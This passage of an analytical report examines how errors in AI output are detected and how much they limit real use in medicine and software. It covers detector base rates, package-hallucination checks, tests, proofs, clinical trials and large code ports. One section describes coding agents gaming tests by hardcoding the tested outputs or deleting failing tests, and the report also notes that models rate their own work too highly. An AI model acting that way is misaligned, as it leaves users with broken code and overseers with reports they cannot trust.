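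VeriFact can't detect omissions, and it treats the record as true, so it would accept the false lines that physicians planted in discharge notes in the *Lancet Digital Health* study. Matching words in a record can also mislead, because a note that reads "denies rectal bleeding" contains the words "rectal bleeding". *VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts symptoms of colorectal cancer from clinical notes, therefore looks for the cited text in the note, then checks whether it describes a finding that this patient has now.

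### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 2% of the claims in a set of notes are false. A detector flags 90% of the false claims (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the true ones (its specificity). Of 1,000 claims, 20 are false, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 5% of the 980 true claims, which is 49. Only 18 of its 67 alarms, or about 27%, are real. In general:

share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

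Here b is the base rate, the share of claims that are false. The table shows what would help.

| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | False claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2 |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 20 | 49 | 29% | 0 |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 18 | 10 | 65% | 2 |
| Two such detectors, both of which must flag a claim | 16 | 2 | 87% | 4 |

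The last row assumes that the detectors err independently, which is unlikely if the same ambiguous note confuses both. Combining the detectors this way also misses twice as many false claims, so it would be a poor choice for catching fatal doses.

Even the original detector is useful. Only two of the 933 claims it passes are false, so a reader can trust those claims more than before. But checking the claims it flags takes the reader's time. In a note with 29 claims, the detector would raise about two alarms, and on average three of every four alarms would be false. A doctor who sees that many false alarms may start dismissing all of them, including the real ones.

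Real detectors can do much worse. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) applied its own verifier to data derived from VeriFact's, where about 8% of the claims in a development sample were unsupported. Only about 29% of the verifier's "not supported" flags were right, and it found only 18% of the unsupported claims. Those figures imply that it labeled about 90% of all claims correctly, which is less than the roughly 92% it would have reached by approving every claim. High overall agreement, such as VeriFact's, is therefore a poor measure of how many errors a detector finds.

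### Letting the system fix what it flags

False alarms are less of a problem if software handles them. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) generated notes from 250 synthetic consultations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked every claim against the transcript and looked for missing facts and misplaced information. The model that wrote the note then revised only the faulty sections, for up to three rounds in the main test.

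Without revision, 26.8% of notes from a specially trained version of Gemma 3 4B passed, compared with 74.8% from GPT-4.1. After three rounds of revision, 75.2% and 98.4% passed. The system then sent the small model's 62 notes that still failed to GPT-4.1, which brought the total to 249 acceptable notes for 250 consultations.

"Acceptable" means that the notes passed the verifier's checks, and no clinician reviewed them. A note could pass with up to a tenth of its claims fabricated or inaccurate, as long as the verifier classified none of them as critical. Repeated revision may also raise the verifier's scores without improving the notes. Of 183 revised notes, 176 received a higher completeness score from the verifier, but 165 became less similar to the dataset's reference notes. That doesn't necessarily make them worse, because the reference notes were often incomplete.

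The combined system cost about 20 cents per note, 99% of which went on verification. Using GPT-4.1 for every note cost about 12 cents per note, because its notes needed fewer rounds. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of a doctor's time.

### Does the detector point to the actual error?

An error detector saves readers more time if it marks the faulty words. *MedHal-Loc* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) inserted one error into each of 300 accurate medical statements and used 295 of them to test whether detectors pointed to the error. Detectors that mark long passages are more likely to hit the error by chance, so the table also shows the result of picking units of the same kind at random.

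| Method | Marked text overlaps the error | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Check each clause against the evidence | 62.0% | 41.7% |
| Resample and compare each sentence | 81.4% | 68.7% |
| FAVA, a model trained to mark errors | 55.3% | About 19% |
| Knowledge graph | 39.3% | 36.0% |

The knowledge-graph method turns a statement into links such as "drug A treats disease B" and checks each link. It did no better than chance, although developers often promote this design as explainable. For about 41% of statements, none of the extracted links covered the error, so the method could not flag it. The result is more credible because Chen and colleagues had developed the detector themselves in earlier work.

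The same detector had an average F1 score of 0.609 at deciding whether a statement contained an error, the second best of five. That isn't a strong result, since flagging every statement gives an F1 score of 0.667 on a test where half the statements are false.

Naturally occurring errors are harder to mark. Three language models marked the faulty words in 40 of these errors, but a human expert who reviewed 18 of them accepted only one marking as clean. Many of the errors reversed a study's whole conclusion, so no single phrase was at fault. A useful warning for such an error would show the reader the original study's conclusion.

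### Looking up a package

Checking a package registry can confirm whether a package exists, but not whether it is safe, because an attacker may have published it under a name that models tend to invent.

Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, therefore give each warning a probability. A package that is missing from the registry starts at 98%. One that exists but is less than 180 days old and names no author starts at 30%, as if reviewers had already seen ten such packages and found three bad. Later reviews update the estimate:

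probability = (3 + confirmed bad) / (10 + all reviewed)

One false alarm lowers the estimated chance that a flagged package is bad from 30% to 27%, and 20 false alarms with no bad packages lower it to 10%. A company could block installation above 90% and have a person review anything above 20%.

The researchers ran the detector on 1,734 pieces of code from six models. In 1,134 responses to ordinary programming tasks, they found no invented packages after allowing for import names. The 600 responses to prompts about obscure or made-up libraries contained 244 cases. Warnings about missing packages had a confidence of about 97% and were right 95.6% of the time. This is weak evidence of good calibration, because the researchers checked the warnings against the same registry lookup that the detector uses.

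The 30% figure has even less support, since it began as an engineering judgment. The extra rules produced ten more warnings, all about two real packages. Hillah and colleagues did not determine whether either package was malicious, and both may be legitimate new projects.

Raj and Sahu report that 90 of their detector's 179 warnings were for packages that exist on PyPI, which a check for existence alone would not have flagged. But 54 of those 90 were for names such as `pil`, `faiss` and `skimage`, which correct code uses to import well-known projects. Many of these 54 were probably false alarms, unless the model had also told the user to install a package under that name. The detector has a list of such import names, but checks it only when PyPI has no matching package, so that an attacker can't use the list to get a malicious package approved.

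Their detector relies mostly on the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub, and an attacker could supply both. Neither detector would flag a trusted package with a compromised dependency.

### Compiling and testing the code

A compiler or type checker checks code against the language's rules and the declared types. It can reject code that calls a function that doesn't exist or uses text where a number is needed. But it would accept a dose of 500 micrograms passed to a function that expects milligrams, because both are numbers, and the patient would get 1,000 times the intended dose. Programmers who anticipate this error can prevent it by defining separate types for the two units.

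Tests run the code and compare its output with the expected output, but only for the inputs tested. A dose calculator might pass tests for children weighing 10 and 20 kilograms and still fail to cap the dose for a heavy adult. Random testing helps, but 1,000 random tests have less than a 10% chance of triggering a fault that affects one input in 10,000. Ordinary tests also rarely check what an attacker could do. Hillah and colleagues cite an audit by Pearce and colleagues in which about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive scenarios were vulnerable.

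A coding agent can also satisfy the tests without solving the problem. It can write a function that returns the expected results only for the tested inputs if it can read the tests, or delete the tests that fail if it can edit them. In the flight-delay study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the seven best-scoring runs had all broken the rules about data. Keeping some tests where the agent can't see or change them makes such shortcuts harder, though hidden tests can be incomplete too.

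### Proving the code correct

A proof that a program is correct covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. Someone first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step. Even an unreliable model can be used to write the proof, because the checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it sounds.

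The checker can't verify that the specification describes what people want. Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof that it does is valid. To exclude this function, the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

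A proof also depends on assumptions about the machine. If a proof assumed the Intel guarantee that gpt-oss 120B invented, the proof would be valid, but the program could still fail on a real chip.

Engineers could prove that an infusion pump never exceeds the rate a nurse enters, but not that the rate is right for the patient, because that depends on how the patient's body responds.

### Relying on a person to notice

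Many systems leave the final check to a person, but people often disagree about what counts as an error. In Chung and colleagues' study, three clinicians agreed on only about a third of the statements that at least one of them had marked as unsupported. Agreement would be higher if statements that none of them marked were included, but the clinicians still often didn't flag the same statements. In Liao and colleagues' study, the three medical students each matched the majority verdict on 80–89% of answers, and the one with the least clinical training was the strictest.

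Careful checking is also too slow for any hospital to do for every note. Chung and colleagues' clinicians spent 1,618 hours on about 40,000 judgments, or roughly 2.4 minutes each. A typical model-written summary contained 28 claims in 164 words, so one person would need more than an hour to check it.

People may also check less because a machine produced the text, a tendency known as automation bias. Most notes contain no hallucination, so a doctor who reads carefully usually finds nothing and has little reason to keep reading that closely. Hillah and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 programmers. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but believed their code was more secure, so asking such programmers how confident they are would not reveal the problem.

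Breaking text into single claims seems to make human review more consistent. In the VeriFact study, clinicians agreed more often on single claims than on whole sentences, and the gap was wider for summaries written by doctors (73.3% for claims against 66.6% for sentences). A sentence can be partly right, which leaves reviewers to decide whether to pass it. However, better agreement doesn't prove that the clinicians found more errors.

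User satisfaction is even weaker evidence. In Raj and Sahu's study, 24 people rated the package detector 4.4 out of 5 on average, and 21 said they would use it. Many of the participants were fellow students of one of the researchers, and the ratings don't show whether the tool helped anyone avoid a bad package.

Models can also check people's work. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which some clinical officers worked with a language model and others did not. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the model. For the model's most serious alerts, the trial also tracked whether the advice was good, whether the clinician followed it, and whether an expert panel considered that decision justified. Measuring automation bias requires this kind of tracking, because a clinician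 who follows every alert without thinking will look careful as long as the alerts are right.

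## How far do these failures still restrict real use?

In a simulation published in October 2026, an AI system correctly diagnosed very hard cases more than twice as often as generalist doctors did. In a trial of 9,691 patients at working clinics in Kenya, a language model gave mostly sound advice but did not significantly improve patients' health. Software engineers have used AI agents to rewrite programs of more than half a million lines. Errors still restrict all of this work, but so do liability, privacy, poor integration and the way people use the tools.

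### Diagnosis in a simulation

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the diagnostic study, which appeared in *Science*. The system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
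|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The comparison on the complex cases is a little unfair to the doctors. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that such cases normally go to specialists or a team from several fields, and the study included neither. It also reports that most of the system's ability came from the underlying models, of which OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed best, and that Microsoft's arrangement of agents added to it.

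The emergency cases reflect ordinary practice better because they come from a database of real visits. But clinicians had already examined those patients and recorded their findings. Unlike real patients, a simulated patient doesn't forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or leave before the test results arrive. The study also didn't measure treatment or patients' health. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has not given a start date.

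The AI's lead over physicians varies by test. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another emergency study, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. The model's lead was 12 percentage points, compared with 33 in Microsoft's emergency set.

### When people describe the symptoms themselves

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested language models with users who had no medical training. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain written scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

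Given a full scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they named a relevant condition in only 66–73% of cases, and participants using a model included one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control group than among participants using a model. All the groups chose the right level of care about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between them.

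Information was lost at two points. First, participants often left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the relevant information, and the participant added more later in just seven of those. Then participants failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models proposed an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

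Hallucination explains little of this. Inconsistency did appear in one alarming case. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Making the answers more reproducible would not be enough. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model on Japanese symptom descriptions with nearly all the randomness removed from its output. Its answers became more reproducible, but it still repeatedly failed to recommend urgent care when the symptoms called for it.

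The three models in the British study are old, and the participants were acting out a scenario instead of worrying about their own health. A newer model might reduce the first loss by asking better questions. It is less clear that it would reduce the second, which depends on what the person does with the answer. Bean and colleagues also repeated the test with a language model playing the participants. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. This is a reason to be careful with results from simulated patients, including Microsoft's.

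### Real patients, with a doctor watching

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the doctor received the transcript and a summary. A second doctor watched every chat over a video call and could stop it.

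Physicians did not have to stop any of the 100 chats, though the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. Physicians spoke up three times, twice to clarify something about emergency symptoms and once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats.

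AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who also attended their appointment, and ranked it first for 55. These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy, because no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 patients, and the doctor who made it could have read AMIE's list beforehand. Evaluators who did not know which plans were AMIE's rated its plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective.

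The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. The patients were also a favorable group, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the researchers excluded known pregnancy and mental health complaints. Patients also needed a device larger than a phone.

Some of the obstacles were practical. In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned, the doctor reported not having had a chance to read AMIE's output before the visit. Halfway through the study, the system became so slow that the researchers replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected only a minimal loss of quality, but the study's results come from a mixture of two systems.

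### Better decisions, but not measurably healthier patients

The Kenyan trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, is much stronger evidence because it had a control group and followed patients afterward. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without GPT-4o. Clinical officers train for a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The model analyzed what the officer typed into the medical record and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore.

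The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

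The model did improve the officers' recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of a nearly identical tool at the same clinics, covered about 40,000 visits and linked better records to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. The simplest explanation for the lack of effect on health is that about 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement.

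In these clinics, unused good advice was a far more common problem than bad advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed only 195 of the 1,000. The panel judged the officer's decision to follow or not follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those 716 included all 195 fully followed alerts and all 42 unsafe or inappropriate ones, officers wrongly passed over some or all of the advice in at least 479 acceptable alerts.

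The trial can't rule out rare harms. Reviewers linked none of its 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalizations and six deaths) to the model, but detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Chatbots compared with other chatbots

Some trials in patients test less than their titles suggest. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google chatbot that helps people get ready for an appointment. After using it, 73.8% felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the same model with only basic instructions. Nobody was randomized to prepare without a chatbot, so the study shows that better instructions help, but not that using a chatbot is better than using none. Dropout could also have affected the result, since the researchers randomized 5,960 adults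 and analyzed conversations from 802.

Clinicians also rated the conversations, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with how participants felt, so a patient's confidence afterward does not necessarily mean the conversation was good.

In *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, Hwang and Lee (2026) randomized 45 dialysis patients in South Korea to standard care, a general chatbot that looked up documents, or a personalized chatbot that used the same documents and the patient's own clinical data. After four weeks, patients with the personalized chatbot had fewer unmet needs for information about medicines and diet than those with the general one (an average of 2.93 against 3.86 on a five-point scale). Neither chatbot was significantly better than standard care, and the effect sizes suggest that the general one may have been slightly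 worse. Only 14 patients per group completed the trial, so a real benefit could have gone undetected.

### A man who replaced his table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

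A man who had decided to remove chloride from his diet replaced his table salt, sodium chloride, with sodium bromide bought online after consulting ChatGPT. He used it for three months and developed bromide poisoning. Doctors in the early 20th century knew the symptoms well, since bromide was then a common ingredient in sedatives. He recovered during a three-week hospital stay.

His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows what answer he got from ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. That answer may not contain a false sentence, because bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. If the man got a similar answer, the failure was an omission, which checking each claim for truth would not have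 caught.

A test in *BMJ Open* tried to measure how often chatbots give bad medical advice by putting 250 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% rated highly problematic. Answers counted as problematic if they could plausibly lead someone without medical training to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

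That rate doesn't apply to everyday questions. According to BMJ Group's press release *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation. Phrasing mattered a great deal, as open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots refused to answer only twice, and other tests have also found that models rarely decline to answer.

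(The release also states that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That would be well over half of all such answers in the study, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the chatbots did not differ significantly in quality. The 29 probably counts all of Grok's problematic answers.)

The researchers ran the test in February 2025 and published the results in April 2026. By then, the companies had replaced most of the models.

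### Who has to check, and who is responsible

OpenAI restricts medical use through its terms of service. In 2025, the terms stated that its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. The company has since introduced ChatGPT for Healthcare, a product for clinicians. The product's terms, quoted in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, require users to verify its information and not to rely "primarily or solely" on it for decisions about a patient.

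Such a clause exists partly because models hallucinate and partly because it determines who is responsible for a mistake. A more accurate model would weaken only the first reason. The clause also relies on clinicians having time to verify what they read and noticing the errors, which they often don't.

Regulators don't always review these tools. In Kenya, the medical device regulator decided that the trial's system fell outside its scope, so the researchers needed ethics approval but no device exemption. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, which includes many medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

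Hospitals add their own restrictions. The Boston hospital's ethics board had AMIE's researchers exclude pregnant patients, and the researchers also excluded mental health complaints because they had never validated the system for these. Both exclusions reflect a lack of evidence rather than a known failure. Privacy rules also slow the work. Hospital staff removed identifying details from AMIE's transcripts by hand before Google could analyze them, and the Kenyan system removed names before any text reached the model.

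### Half a million lines in 11 days

In software, some restrictions that seemed sensible a year or two ago no longer apply. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner reports using Claude to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work and estimated the AI bill at about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line.

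Nobody could have read all of Bun's new code closely in that time. One person reading 500 lines an hour for eight hours a day would need 134 working days to read 535,000 lines. Projects on this scale have to rely on automatic checks instead.

A port suits such checks unusually well because a working version already exists. Its tests record what the program should do with particular inputs, and tests that run the whole program from the outside can be reused when its language changes. An agent can translate one part, run the tests, read the failures and try again without a person judging each attempt. Where no test exists, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results. Rust's compiler also rejects many memory errors that Zig's compiler accepts.

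Having an agent port an existing program and testing the result deals with most invented functions and inconsistent answers. Outdated knowledge also matters less because the existing code shows what the program must do, although the agent can still choose an outdated version of an outside library. Bugs in the original program can also survive the port if the tests accept them as correct.

The two rewrites are still weak evidence about programming in general. They are success stories told by or about the people who did them, and failed rewrites get less attention. GitHub's engineer estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two, but no second team did the same work without AI. Line counts and completion dates also don't measure defects that appear later. Perry and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on the security of AI-assisted code, but it used much older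 tools, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence about defects.

### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI, a research group, graded six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, according to its report *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when people graded it by hand against that standard. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

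This result is consistent with the code rewrites, because someone porting a program can define success in advance and check it automatically, while a research report has no such test. Epoch found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. These are mostly failures of judgment, and a model could make all of them without stating anything false.

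The models also ranked their own output above better work by people. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace a human editor with a second pass by the same model, which may approve a draft that an expert would reject.

Epoch's standard is high, and a model can be useful without meeting it. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. An employer who would pay a contractor for a first draft and have staff revise it could reasonably use either model instead. The tasks also come from one organization and lean toward research, so they don't measure how often a model would satisfy, for example, the maintainers of a payment system.

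Inconsistency is the more serious limit for agents that act on live records. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 20 attempts for fewer than half of Li and colleagues' business tasks. A programmer can undo a bad code edit, but a mistaken refund or cancellation affects a customer immediately. A company could sensibly let an agent rewrite its booking software in a test environment but still require a person to approve each cancellation.

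### What causes each restriction

| Restriction | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Clinicians must verify a model's answer before using it | Hallucination and liability |
| Dosing and treatment advice needs a current guideline beside it | Stale knowledge |
| Patients can't safely rely on a chatbot alone to judge urgency | Missing information from the patient, misjudged urgency and inconsistency |
| Trials leave out pregnant and psychiatric patients | Missing evidence |
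| Hospitals strip names from records before a model or company sees them | Privacy |
| Doctors don't read or act on sound output | Poor integration and habit |
| Programmers must look up package names and versions | Hallucination and stale knowledge |
| Code without good tests needs close human review | Hallucination about behavior, ordinary bugs and shortcuts |
| Agents need approval before changing live records | Inconsistency |
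| Reports and analyses need an expert editor | Weak judgment |

These attributions are partly guesswork, because most restrictions have several causes and nobody has removed the causes one at a time to see which restrictions would disappear. But many of the listed restrictions would remain even if a model never hallucinated, because it would still need a current guideline, a patient who mentions the important symptom and a doctor who reads the summary.

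### Is caution costing more than it saves?

The case against caution starts from the shortcomings of care without AI. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to the Kenyan trial paper. The paper also cites an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system, so poor care is a large part of the problem. The Kenyan tool cost about four US cents per patient, and patients' antibiotic bills fell by about 15 cents. Among its serious alerts, correct ones that were ignored far outnumbered wrong ones. Demanding proof of better health before using such a tool means waiting for a very large trial while officers go on making mistakes that the tool could have flagged.

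Keeping models out of clinics doesn't stop patients from using them. The Google study cites a poll in which a quarter of American adults used AI tools for health advice. In software, the Bun port would have been impossible if every line had to be read before it was accepted. A team that insists on reading every line will put a lot of work into checks that a good test suite can do better.

The opposing case is that people use these systems in ways that nobody has tested. Developers can offer a chatbot to millions of people without a trial, and in the trial that Bean and colleagues ran, chatbots did not help participants. The Kenyan trial had trained officers, a structured record and a clinic group that regularly audits its care, so its results are weak evidence of how well a chatbot would help a frightened person without that support. Both randomized studies also used GPT-4o, which newer models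 had already replaced when the results appeared in 2026. Newer models are probably better, but companies are asking patients to accept that based on benchmarks, which did not predict how Bean and colleagues' participants would do.

The case for using models with less caution is stronger when a trained person makes the decision and the model only comments on it, as in the Kenyan trial. The worst likely result there is a bad alert that the officer ignores, and the trial found few bad alerts. The case is also stronger for code with thorough tests. It is much weaker when a patient uses a chatbot in place of a clinician, because a missed emergency may leave no chance to correct the advice. It is also weak for agents that change live records unattended, even though the companies that build them have the tests and logs to measure how often they fail.
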